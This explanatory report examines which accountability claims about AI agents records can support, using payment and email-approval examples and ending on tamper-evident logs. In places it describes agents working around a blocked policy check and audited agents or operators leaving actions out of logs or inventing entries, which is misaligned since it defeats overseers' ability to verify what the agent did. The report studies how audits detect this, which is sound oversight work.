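# What Accountability Claims AI Agent Architectures Can Support

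## What is an accountability claim about an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that acts on the world by calling tools, together with the software that runs the model. Organisations already use agents to process documents, answer customers and write production code, and Google has proposed a protocol that lets agents make payments. An accountability claim is a statement about an agent that someone else may need to check. For example, an operator might claim that the agent is the version the customer approved, that it sent a particular email, that a person signs off every payment, or that it is safe. Operators make these claims in documentation, answers to procurement questions and incident reports. Whether anyone can check a claim depends largely on which records exist and who wrote those records.

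### One payment, from request to effect

Suppose a user tells a shopping agent to buy a certain pair of running shoes overnight if the price drops below $120. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, divides such an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold. The model takes in text and produces text. The harness turns that text into actions and the outcomes back into text for the model, in a repeating loop of planning, acting and observing. The scaffold connects the model to tools, which are outside programs such as a product search or a payment service. People often call the harness and scaffold together the harness.

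*Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the specification for Google's AP2 scheme, describes how an agent makes a purchase while the user is away. The user must first give permission. The agent drafts an "open mandate", a list of constraints on what it may buy and pay, and passes it to a "trusted surface", a screen that must work without any language model. The user reads and signs the constraints there. The mandate includes the agent's public key, so only that agent can use it. In company systems built on the OAuth standard, an authorisation server does the corresponding job and issues each permission as a grant.

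At three in the morning the price falls. The model produces structured text that names a tool and its arguments (the shoe, the size, the shop). This text has no effect in the world until the harness reads it and runs the tool, and some harnesses first ask a person for approval. The shop then signs and returns a checkout. The agent uses its own key to sign two "closed" mandates, one for the goods and one for the payment. A hash (a short fingerprint of a file that changes if the file does) ties both mandates to that exact checkout.

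The payment mandate goes to the credential provider, the party that supplies the user's payment details. The provider releases a payment credential only if the mandate matches the user's constraints. It is an example of a gateway, a component that a whole class of actions must pass through and that can record or block them. A company's outgoing mail server can be a gateway for email. The shop runs a similar check on the goods, its payment processor takes the money, and the shoes ship. The agent's environment is everything it can read or change, including the shop's stock and the user's bank balance.

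| Step | Record that could exist | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Request and model output | Transcript of prompts and replies | Harness; also the company serving the model, if it keeps logs |
| Permission | Signed open mandate, or an entry in a grant log | User, through the trusted surface; authorisation server |
| Tool call | Tool name, arguments, result | Harness |
| Checkout | Signed checkout, then a checkout receipt | Merchant |
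| Release of payment details | Log of the check and its result | Credential provider |
| Payment | Signed payment receipt; line on a statement | Payment processor; bank |

An agent's payments are about as well documented as its actions get, because each party to a payment keeps its own records. But an agent that reads a customer's file and passes a garbled summary to another agent may leave no trace outside the harness.

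Even payment records are incomplete. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. This can happen under AP2 because the payment side holds only the payment mandate, which contains a hash in place of the shopping basket. In a dispute, the agent or the merchant can produce the mandate for the goods. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) adds that such records can show what information each participant received, which is little help to a user whose agent bought something unapproved. AP2 also allows one company to play several or all of the protocol's roles, so the many writers in the table may be a single company.

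### Accountability, auditability, auditing

These records alone do not make anyone accountable. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about European governance, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. It need not impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to apply pressure. But some consequence must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. Bovens also considers transparency insufficient, since publishing a document does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise it.

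*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles about non-governmental organisations alone. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), Bovens's definition became popular in computer science because a systematic literature review had adopted it. A better reason to use it for agents is that it requires one to name who answers to whom. In the shoe example, the actor is the company that runs the shopping agent, and the forum might be the customer, the bank's dispute desk or a court. Cranefield and Oren explore a more ambitious arrangement, in which software agents themselves give accounts and demand them from others.

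*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often confuse. It defines accountability as the goal of enabling an auditor to determine whether the system followed its policy and, if not, who or what was responsible. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence for the auditor to do this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what happened, checking it against the policy and assigning responsibility.

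The paper's running example is a company agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor needs to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. Suppose the log lists the query and the email but omits that a policy check blocked the first draft, that the agent retried with altered text, and that a person approved the second attempt. The auditor then cannot tell whether the agent followed the policy or worked around it. A single log entry can also be incomplete, for example if it records that the agent called a database but not what it asked or what came back.

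Nian and colleagues use cases like these to derive five requirements for a defensible audit: the action, its context, enough recorded fields to decide whether it complied, the chain of responsibility behind it, and protection of the record against later changes. They conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. Auditability does seem necessary, but it is far from sufficient, because their definition of accountability ends with the auditor's finding, and Bovens's forum and its consequences come after that. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction from an engineering perspective, between tracing a technical failure to its source and allocating legal or organisational responsibility. The two vocabularies are compatible if "accountability" keeps Bovens's meaning and the other two terms keep their narrower technical meanings.

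### Kinds of claim

Accountability claims differ in what they are about, and the differences decide what evidence could bear on them.

An identity claim is a claim that the running system is a particular one, such as "this is the agent your security team approved". It covers the agent's tools and controls as well as its model. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proposes comparing the identifiers logged during a run with the documented versions of the model, the tool descriptions and controls such as the approval gate. Hardware attestation, a signed report of which software a protected machine loaded, can help with part of this comparison.

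An occurrence claim is that a particular event happened, such as "the agent sent this email on 6 March". An absence claim is that something did not happen, such as "it never opened the payroll folder". A claim of universal conformity covers a whole class of actions, such as "a person approved every payment". Absence claims are similar to universal ones, because "it never opened the folder" is a statement about every action the agent took. One good record can establish an occurrence, but absence and universal conformity also require some reason to believe that no actions are missing from the records.

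Claims about reasons explain why the agent acted, such as "it refused the refund because the receipt was too old". Safety claims, such as "this agent is safe to deploy", usually cover users and situations the agent has not yet encountered. Cranefield and Oren describe an old distinction between two kinds of account. A steward's financial accounts could be checked against clear standards for truth and accuracy, while a politician's account before an assembly had to persuade people who might disagree about the standards themselves. Claims about occurrences resemble the steward's accounts, while claims about reasons and safety share a good deal with the politician's.

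Zhao lists six claims that operators commonly make. Four are universal claims, the kind that needs the most complete records: that the operator logs every external action, that a person approves every external transmission, that the agent follows a given policy, and that the logs are complete and tamper-proof. Of the other two, one is an identity claim and one rests on an evaluation of how well an agent catches excessive permissions. The list has no claims about single occurrences or reasons, probably because those come up in disputes rather than in sales documents.

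### Why agents make old audit problems harder

Auditors have long checked statements against records. In a well-run firm, one employee approves a payment and another makes it, and an auditor can trace a third party's confirmation into the firm's books. Zhao points out that, by default, an agent writes its own log and nothing else records each action, so an auditor has no independent record to check the log against. The agent often also records the approvals it receives. For example, a log entry showing that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window comes from the same software whose conduct is in question.

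*Hearsay* (2026), a study of the records that harnesses write, describes a record that was incomplete even though nobody had tampered with it. In a run of SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, the model sent three tool calls in one reply. The harness accepts only one per turn, so it refused the reply, and the model then sent a single call. A ledger outside the harness held all four messages of the exchange, but the harness's own record held only the last two, so a reader of that record would not know that the model had tried to make three calls at once.

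Many popular tools are not designed to produce evidence for outsiders. *Right to History* (2026) examined several agent frameworks and found one with no audit log, another whose pause-for-approval feature leaves no verifiable history, and a third that reduces approval to an on/off switch. It concludes that researchers and companies have built ways to restrict agents but neglected ways to prove afterwards what they did. Official guidance has started to address this. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity centre of NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that the agent systems themselves cannot tamper with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for authorised parties to be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's actions. It assigns responsibility for logging to the parties that build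 or run the agents under audit: developers design the logging, deployers configure and protect it, and whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, joins up the trails across them.

Speed adds to the difficulty because an agent can take several consequential actions before a person notices any of them. More of the checking therefore has to happen afterwards, using whatever records survive.

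The system being audited also keeps changing. In *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) observe that companies revise frontier models without publishing a schedule, and that the models' owners only weakly understand the new capabilities and limitations. In their view, this makes it inadequate to hold a single product team to account, because responsibility is now spread across a supply chain of model developers, application developers and users. Agents can also pick up third-party skills (packaged add-on abilities) while they run. With all these changes, the agent that acts in June may be very different from the one a customer approved in March.

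### From claims about developers to claims about agents

People working on AI policy were discussing checkable claims before agents were much of a concern. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) raised the concern that AI companies were publishing ethics principles that bound nobody and that outsiders could not compare with the companies' behaviour. It proposed that developers make "verifiable claims", meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. This standard is loose, because a claim can meet it even if no obtainable record could show it to be true.

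They sorted the means of support into institutions (such as third-party audits), software (such as audit trails) and hardware (such as secure chips). They noted that aircraft already carried flight recorders, while AI systems lacked traceable logs of their design and operation, and they asked standards bodies to develop audit-trail requirements for safety-critical uses. But they focused on how the developer built a system and whether that system was safe, secure, fair and respectful of privacy.

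In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) shifted attention to agents already in use, because testing before release could not account for what users and deployers would add later, such as new tools or further training. They defined visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used, and assessed three ways to get it. Agent identifiers would let a website or bank recognise that it is dealing with an agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring would flag or stop bad behaviour as it happens, and need not leave a stored record. Activity logs would help people investigate incidents afterwards.

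Chan and colleagues also noted that what a record-keeper can see depends on its position. The company that deploys an agent can generally see all the agent's outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only the requests that reach its own service. They sought information for governing agents in general and did not work out which record would settle a particular statement about a particular agent.

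Researchers developed that narrower question during 2026. In April, Nian and colleagues asked what a record must contain before an auditor can judge a single action. In September, *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) asked which claims an agent's stored records can support. It warned that a record can be intact and still false, or can carry an agent's valid signature and still document a breach of policy. In October, Zhao moved from single actions to general statements such as "a person approves every external email", and argued that nobody can check such a statement until it specifies its policy, its scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) built on that work in November and added the requirement that a decision's record state explicitly what it does not establish.

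## When is a claim verifiable, falsifiable or unsupported?

Suppose a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends, but does not specify whether one approval can cover ten emails, which months the claim applies to, or what counts as a record of approval. Two careful auditors could then read the same logs and reach opposite conclusions.

Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and a decision rule for turning those records into a verdict. The claim must also specify who writes the records, and the auditor must be able to obtain them. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these things. The idea comes from ordinary assurance work. Under the international standard ISAE 3000, practitioners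 ask whether the criteria are suitable and whether they can get the evidence before they accept a job.

Zhao rewrites the firm's statement as a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an outside address during March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7. Under this made-up policy, each such email must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email. The claim relies on the agent's own log, the authorisation server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries.

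The new claim is narrower than the old one. It doesn't cover emails without attachments, and it allows one grant to list several documents for one recipient, so that a person can approve a batch at once. A customer who remembers only the old claim may think a good verdict covers more than it does.

### What a check found, and what a check could find

A check of the rewritten claim can return three verdicts. The claim is contradicted if the records establish that an authentic action within its scope broke the policy. If the breach is the absence of something, such as a grant, the log where it would have appeared must also have no gaps for the relevant period. The claim is supported if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope, and all of those actions followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

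"Verifiable", "falsifiable" and "unsupported" describe what a check could show, given the records someone could obtain. "Contradicted" and "undecidable" are results of a check that somebody has made. A verifiable claim can still be contradicted, because the records that could have proved it true may prove it false. It can also be undecidable, for example if the authorisation server has lost its log.

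A claim is falsifiable but not verifiable if some possible records would prove it false but none would prove it true. It is unsupported if no possible records would prove it true or false. When an audit of a falsifiable but not verifiable claim finds nothing wrong, the result is therefore "undecidable", however many entries the auditor reads, though many operators would probably report it as a pass.

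Work in formal philosophy uses these words in nearly this sense. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) defines a proposition as verifiable if some method never errs and eventually settles on the proposition exactly when it is true. A proposition is refutable if its negation is verifiable, and decidable if it is both verifiable and refutable. In the paper's example, someone watching an unknown program run will eventually see it halt if it is going to, but no amount of watching can prove that it never will. *Experimental verifiability and topology* (2021) defines "falsifiable" as having a verifiable negation, which matches the 2017 definition of "refutable".

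Writers on AI use these terms less consistently. Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as a kind of falsifiable statement, which merges the two terms, although they accepted that some important claims cannot be verified. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose a standard profile for agents at banks. Its central claim is that the agent works reliably within a stated boundary, and they call this falsifiable because each part of the boundary determines tests that can fail. For instance, a claim about human approval fails if the approval logs show people accepting everything by reflex. They also call a profile "verified" once a qualified independent assessor has run the tests. Here the word mostly describes who did the testing, because an agent can pass all of those tests and still fail the next one.

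The meaning of "unsupported" varies even more. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), on evaluating agents built from separate modules, calls a claim unsupported if the evidence conflicts with it or if a condition for interpreting the evidence fails. It uses "unresolved" only for experiments that cannot distinguish between the relevant explanations. In this report's terminology, some of the claims it calls unsupported are contradicted.

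*Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) is closer to the ordinary meaning of "unsupported". In its scheme, a claim that another organisation received a message needs a receipt signed by that organisation. A log entry or a successful transmission cannot replace the receipt. Without it, the claim is unsupported, although the message may well have arrived.

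*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) uses "falsifiability" for a related requirement, that an agent should be able to state the conditions under which its own conclusion would no longer hold.

People also disagree about how to treat missing evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Claims Independently Challengeable* (Tiltack, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol for publishing claims that AI helped to produce. Each requirement yields confirming evidence, a counterexample or a finding that nobody can verify it, and either of the last two blocks publication. Blocking an unverifiable claim is reasonable before publication, because refusing to publish does not accuse anyone of misconduct. An auditor reviewing past events cannot treat missing evidence the same way, because a missing record would then become a finding of misconduct.

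### What one record can settle

One good record of an event can establish that it happened and refute a claim that it didn't. For example, a single record of the agent opening the payroll folder refutes "it never opened the payroll folder". Establishing that an event didn't happen takes a complete record. Refuting "the agent sent this email on 6 March" therefore takes a complete record of that day's emails with this one missing.

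Universal claims are like absence claims. One unapproved payment refutes "a person approved every payment", and only evidence covering every payment supports it. Karl Popper emphasised a similar asymmetry in science, where a single observation can contradict a universal law but no number of observations can prove one.

The reason is different, though. A scientific law covers an unlimited number of cases, whereas March is over and the agent sent a finite number of emails. *Experimental verifiability and topology* notes that if each statement in a finite set is verifiable, so is the statement that all of them are true. An auditor who can establish that a person approved each of 40 emails can therefore establish that a person approved all 40, but it is difficult to know that the agent sent no others.

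By contrast, the claim "our agent will never send an unapproved email" has no end date, so even perfect records could only falsify it. Operators who want supportable claims should limit them to periods that have ended.

Even a single exception can be hard to prove. If a policy forbids emails to a certain address, one record of a delivery there is enough. If the policy requires a grant to send an email, the auditor must show that no grant existed. That is an absence claim, so it depends on a complete record of grants.

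Zhao leaves out sampling and materiality (how large an error must be before it matters), both of which professional auditors use. A single unapproved email in a million contradicts the March claim. A claim about a rate would often be more realistic, but it has to be assessed differently. Genin and Kelly count a hypothesis as verifiable from random samples if, for any limit on the chance of error, some method stays within that limit and, when the hypothesis is true, becomes more likely to conclude that it is as the sample grows.

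Random flips can verify, in this sense, that a coin's bias lies inside an open range, but they can only refute the hypothesis that the bias is exactly one half. By the same reasoning, a sample could verify that the agent's rate of unapproved emails is below 1%, but could only refute a rate of exactly zero. The auditor would still need to draw the sample from all the emails, and the agent's log may not include them all.

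### One email claim in five states of evidence

Zhao assesses the March claim under five states of evidence, using records constructed for teaching. In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It shows that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves a single outside lawyer, and that someone has configured an approval step. This establishes what the agent could do, but the March claim is undecidable because a configuration does not record emails.

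In State B, the agent's log links an email sent on 4 March to a grant. The authorisation server recorded at 10:02:11 that a user approved this grant for the same recipient and attachment, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later. The gateway's own hash of the attachment matches that of the approved file. This email therefore met the policy, but the March claim lacks support until the auditor has matched every other delivery to a grant.

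In State C, the agent emailed a document to a press address on 6 March. Its log records that the user clicked a confirmation in the chat window but lists no grant. The gateway logged the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant time, contains no grant that covers it. The March claim is contradicted because P-7 requires a grant and there was none, even though the user may well have wanted to send the email.

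In State D, the agent's log has neither a grant for an email nor a correlation identifier, the shared number that lets an auditor match entries across logs. The server's log for that hour disappeared in a storage migration. The verdict is undecidable because a grant may have existed, so the auditor would be wrong to report a breach of P-7. The auditor should report the lost log separately, as a failure of record-keeping.

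In State E, the log is signed and hash-chained and passes verification, but it contains only three of the four external emails with attachments that the gateway shows from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The server has no matching grant. The verdict for the fourth email is undecidable until another record, such as an identifier for the program that connected to the gateway, shows who sent it.

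Only State C settles the March claim, and it does so against the firm. The other states are still useful to the operator, because whoever finds the claim undecidable must say what was missing. After State D, the firm should log the correlation identifier on every email, and after State E, it should have the gateway record which program sent each one.

### How one missing field makes a policy undecidable

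The problem in State D is an example of a more general result from Nian and colleagues. Their five requirements for an audit correspond to five measurable dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | How they measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of needed fields that survive for each recorded action |
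| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the record shows; how much of the run is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of policies that the record can decide; delay before a violation is detectable |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a full chain back to the originator; average length of the recovered chain |
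| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Four levels: none, append-only, hash-chained, signed; time needed to verify |

Most dimensions need two measures because a record can fail in two ways. A log that lists every tool call but omits the arguments and results has full coverage, yet a reader can recover almost nothing from it. A log that shows nine out of ten phases might be missing one step or a thousand.

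Their result concerns structural policies, which are rules a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". Each policy has a set of required fields, and deciding the policy takes all of them. If one is missing from every relevant entry in a record, the policy is undecidable from that record.

Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result. It is close to a definition of "required". In practice, though, an engineer who chooses the log's fields before deployment also chooses which policies anyone can check later, and recording more events with the same fields does not make more policies checkable.

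The theorem needs some care when a policy has several conditions. Suppose a policy allows emails only to internal addresses and only with approval. A log that records recipients but not approvals can never show that an email complied, but it can show that an email to an outsider broke the policy. So when a field is missing, compliance can never be established, but a violation sometimes can. The theorem holds as stated if "required" means that neither verdict is possible without the field.

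The share of actions that were recorded cannot be calculated from the log alone, because the log does not show how many actions really happened. Nian and colleagues also call a run auditable when its measures reach thresholds that the deployer chooses. With a threshold of 99%, one relevant action in a hundred could be missing from the record, and it could be the unapproved one. A run can therefore be auditable in their sense even when nobody can support the universal claim that a person approved every action. The framework does not cover semantic rules, such as a ban on disclosing anything that could identify a customer.

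### Why the same records force the same verdict

Zhao uses a simple model to prove that claims cannot be supported under certain conditions. In this model, the audited party is the agent and the team that runs it. It writes its own records and may leave out actions, but it never records an action it did not take. Independent writers, such as a gateway or an authorisation server run by other teams, accurately record whatever passes through them, and the audited party cannot alter or forge their records. If such a writer records an approval from a signed-in account, the account's owner gave it.

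A "world" in this model is one complete history of the period, including the records it left behind. A decision rule is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

The basic lemma concerns two worlds that leave the same records for the rule to read, although the claim is true in one and false in the other. A sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. Its verdict depends only on the records, so it must be the same in both worlds. "Supported" would be wrong in the world where the claim is false, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the world where it is true.

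Zhu and Chang (2026), in *ClaimReceipt*, state a more general form of this idea, for experiments in which agents buy and sell from each other. Write τ for a complete run, c(τ) for whether the claim is true of it, and φ(τ) for the evidence that survives. The evidence is sufficient for the claim exactly when, for every pair of runs:

φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) implies c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

The paper applied this test to twelve claims about its simulated sales and experiments. Neither final scores, transcripts nor ordinary signed receipts determined any of them. A receipt that was opened to reveal the transaction's private details determined six. The paper's full scheme determined all twelve, but it was designed for those claims.

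Sufficiency in this sense is a high standard, because the evidence must settle whether the claim is true, whatever happened. A claim can be falsifiable on much weaker evidence, as long as some possible records could arise only if the claim were false.

Zhao's proposition describes such a case. Suppose the policy requires a grant for each action. The records show an action within the claim's scope, but the grant log, complete for the relevant period, has no grant covering it. Then "contradicted" is correct in every world with these records. The action must have happened, because independent writers are accurate and the audited party does not invent actions. Any grant for it would be in the complete log, and the audited party could not have removed it.

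Hsu and colleagues reason similarly about platforms on which bank staff build their own agents. A claim about such a platform covers every session it hosts, so one counterexample would falsify it. They therefore want assurance to come from the design of the platform's controls, and hostile testing to be used to look for a counterexample.

Three corollaries then show when support is out of reach.

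By the coverage corollary, a sound rule never returns "supported" if, in every world, the agent could have taken one more violating action without changing the independent records. If the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. If the claim is true, there is another possible world where the agent also sent, for example, an unapproved email and left it out of its log. All the records are the same in both worlds, but the claim is false in the second, so the lemma applies. An auditor who reads only the audited party's records is always in this position.

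A claim that no violations occurred needs evidence that rules out unrecorded ones, such as a log from a gateway that every relevant action must pass through, or a proof about the system's design. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes a property called complete mediation: no tool call can take effect in any reachable state without passing an enforcement point. Software can check this property on a simplified, finite model of the workflow, but someone would still have to show that the deployed system matches the model.

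Experiments can establish coverage in another way. Zhu and Chang committed to a list of 30 runs before any started. When they withheld one run's final receipt, their software reported coverage as inconclusive, because the list showed that a receipt should exist. When they withheld the private evidence for every run, coverage still passed but the claims about money became inconclusive. A deployed agent has no advance list of the emails it will send, so it needs something like a gateway to establish how many it sent. Zhu and Chang also acknowledge that no system of receipts can detect a transaction that someone hid from the witness.

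The authorisation corollary concerns policies that require a person to approve each action along with the details that determine its effect, such as the recipient and attachment. If the independent records don't show such an approval for some action, no sound rule returns "supported". In a twin world where nobody gave the approval, the independent records are the same, and the agent's log can still contain a line recording that the user confirmed. The same argument applies if the independent record omits one of these details. For example, a server log that records only that the user approved an email to the lawyer does not rule out that the user had a different attachment in mind.

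Under the corollary on integrity and completeness, signatures, hash chains and checkpoints held by outsiders do not fix a lack of coverage, because they protect only the entries that the audited party submitted. An action that was never entered breaks no signature and alters no checkpoint. Zhao cites an experiment from *Hearsay* in which a hash chain over a harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications.

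All three corollaries give necessary conditions, so a claim could meet them and still lack support for some other reason.

Under these assumptions, the March claim can be unsupported, falsifiable or verifiable, depending on which records the auditor has. If the auditor has only the agent's log, the claim is unsupported, because the log may omit grants that were issued and emails that were sent. If the auditor also has a complete grant log, the claim becomes falsifiable, because an email in the agent's log with no matching grant contradicts it. The auditor still cannot verify the claim, since the agent could have left an unapproved email out of its log. If the auditor also has a complete log from a gateway that all external email must pass through, the claim becomes verifiable, because the auditor can check every delivery for a matching grant.

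### What changes if the audited party can invent entries

The model assumes that the audited party may omit actions but never makes them up. This assumption is not always safe. *Record Sufficiency* cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed a change in their organisation thought it was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing and content of records, categorised events favourably or falsified records.

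Zhao's assumption covers only actions, not approvals. The proof of the authorisation corollary needs a party whose log can contain an approval that nobody gave, so the model already allows false records of approval.

The three corollaries still hold if the audited party can also invent actions. Their proofs show that support is impossible by finding a second world with the same records, and allowing invented actions adds worlds without removing any.

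The proposition becomes weaker because it depends on an action having happened, and an entry in the agent's own log no longer establishes that. With the agent's log and a complete grant log, the March claim goes from falsifiable but not verifiable to unsupported, because any email that appears unapproved might never have been sent.

The possibility of forgery affects the verdict even in State C. The gateway shows that an email left the agent's account, but people may share this account, so only the agent's own entry shows that the agent sent it. If someone could have forged that entry, perhaps to blame the agent for an employee's email, the agent may have done nothing wrong, and the verdict changes from contradicted to undecidable. It would change back if the gateway recorded which program had sent the email. An operator rarely has a motive to forge evidence against its own agent, so in practice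 an auditor would probably still believe the entry, but based on a judgement about motives rather than proof.

Evidence that supports the March claim is more reliable here than evidence that contradicts it. If the gateway's log is complete and every delivery in it has a matching grant, the claim is true regardless of what the agent's log contains.

If the audited party can invent actions in its own log, claims about single occurrences probably lose the most support. A log entry showing that the agent scanned a file before opening it is proof only if the party cannot invent actions, and operators have a motive to invent entries like this one. Checking the gateway's log against the agent's reveals omissions, and checking in the other direction reveals entries for emails that were never sent. This does not work for actions that leave no outside trace, which may include scanning a file.

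Checking a record's format does not show whether the record is true either, because that depends on something outside the record. *Record Sufficiency* tested four mechanical checks on records of individual decisions and found that a false record passes all of them. The simplest check, which compares a record with its required format, accepted one whose claim, rule, scope and limits were all blank.

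Each verdict should therefore include its assumptions. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* proposes that a claim about evidence state the event, the supporting mechanism, the assumptions, what the claim does not establish and the threat it addresses. For example, if someone lodges a hash of an approval record with an outside party, the hash can support the claim that the record has not changed since then. The claim that the approval was genuine needs separate evidence.

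### Six common claims

Zhao applies the method to the six claims that operators commonly make. For each claim, the table gives the minimum evidence needed and what that evidence still could not establish.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | Still out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed agent is the one we documented | Identifiers in the run's records for the model, tool descriptions and controls match the versions in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the system's controls |
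| Every external action is logged | Each action, with its details, matched in both directions against an independent record that all such actions must reach | Whether an action bypassed every recorded path |
| A person approves every external transmission | A user-approved grant that covers each action and its details and was valid when the action ran | What the approver understood; legal responsibility |
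| The agent follows policy P | The policy text and version, applied to the records that the logging and approval claims need | Rules that depend on meaning, such as "discloses no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | Signatures and chain checked against keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; completeness tested against a record the agent does not write | Whether the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
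| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | Named versions, a trivial baseline for each data source and a repeatable run | Whether the result carries over to a new deployment |

The claim that an agent logs every external action can be unsupported, falsifiable or verifiable, depending on which records are available. The agent's log cannot show its own omissions, so the claim is unsupported if that log is the only record. An independent record of some of the actions makes the claim falsifiable, because an auditor can refute it with one email that the agent is known to have sent but that is missing from its log. Verification requires a record that no external action can bypass. A company can create one for email by sending all of it through a gateway. An agent that can also browse the web, run code and call other companies' services has many more ways to act externally,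 and the operator needs such a record for each of them. An operator with a gateway only for email would do better to claim that it logs every external email.

The claim that logs are complete and tamper-proof combines two statements that need different evidence. Completeness is verifiable if a second record covers everything. "Tamper-proof" means that nobody could alter the log, which no set of records can show. Signatures and an outside checkpoint can show at most that nobody has altered the entries since the checkpoint, so operators can defend only the term "tamper-evident".

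## What does a tamper-evident log prove?

A tamper-evident log doesn't prevent later changes, but it ensures that they leave a discrepancy a checker can find. Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) calls it impractical to stop a dishonest log-keeper from altering or destroying records in its own custody, and aims only to detect such tampering. Detection requires a reference to compare the log with, so its reliability depends heavily on who holds that reference.

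The problem long predates AI agents. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) begins with the laboratory notebook. Its pages are numbered and sewn in, so it is difficult to remove or insert one without leaving signs, and a notary can stamp it regularly. Digital files have no such safeguards, so Haber and Stornetta looked for a way to date the data itself, whatever medium held it.

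### Hashes, chains, signatures and dates

Suppose an agent's harness writes four entries on 6 March:

1. The agent read a contract.
2. The agent opened the payroll folder.
3. A user approved an email to a lawyer.
4. The agent sent an email to a newspaper.

The operator would prefer that nobody saw entries 2 and 4.

The simplest protection is a hash. If a customer keeps the hash of entry 2, the operator can't later produce a different entry 2 without the customer noticing, because nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The customer doesn't need to see the entry in the meantime. Haber and Stornetta used this property to let people date a document without showing it to the dating service.

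A hash chain links the entries together. Write eₙ for the nth entry, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of text. Then:

h₁ = H(e₁), and hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ) for every later entry

The last value, h₄, is the head of the chain. Changing, removing or reordering any entry changes the head, so one short value can stand for the whole log. But computing hashes requires no secret key, so whoever changes an entry can also recompute every hash after it.

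A digital signature limits who can alter the log without detection. The log-keeper signs each new head with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can change an entry and recompute the hashes but can't sign the resulting head. The operator has the key, so signatures don't prevent the operator from altering the log and signing the new head.

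An intruder who takes over the logging machine may also get the key. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a scheme for this case, in which the machine uses a one-way function to derive a new secret key for each entry from the previous key, then erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 3 can't read the first three entries or alter them undetectably, but can forge anything from then on. This would help if a malicious web page hijacked an honest operator's agent, but not if the operator was dishonest from the start, because it could keep the old keys.

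A trusted timestamp adds a date. A dating service receives a hash, appends the time, signs both and returns the result. Haber and Stornetta worried that the service might collude with a client to give a false date, so they linked the certificates. Each certificate contains the previous client's hash, and each client also learns who came next. A challenger who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for their certificate, check that it contains the hash from the doubted one, and continue to the client after that. To back-date a document, the service would have to change certificates that other people already hold. They thought the only remaining attack was to fabricate a chain longer than the most suspicious challenger would follow.

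Publishing the hashes makes that attack much harder. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) recounts that the company Surety has used these ideas since 1995 and was publishing its current hash in the New York Times in 2018. A forger would also have to change old copies of the newspaper. But a timestamp shows only that a document existed by a certain date, and as Haber and Stornetta noted, it might have been written long before.

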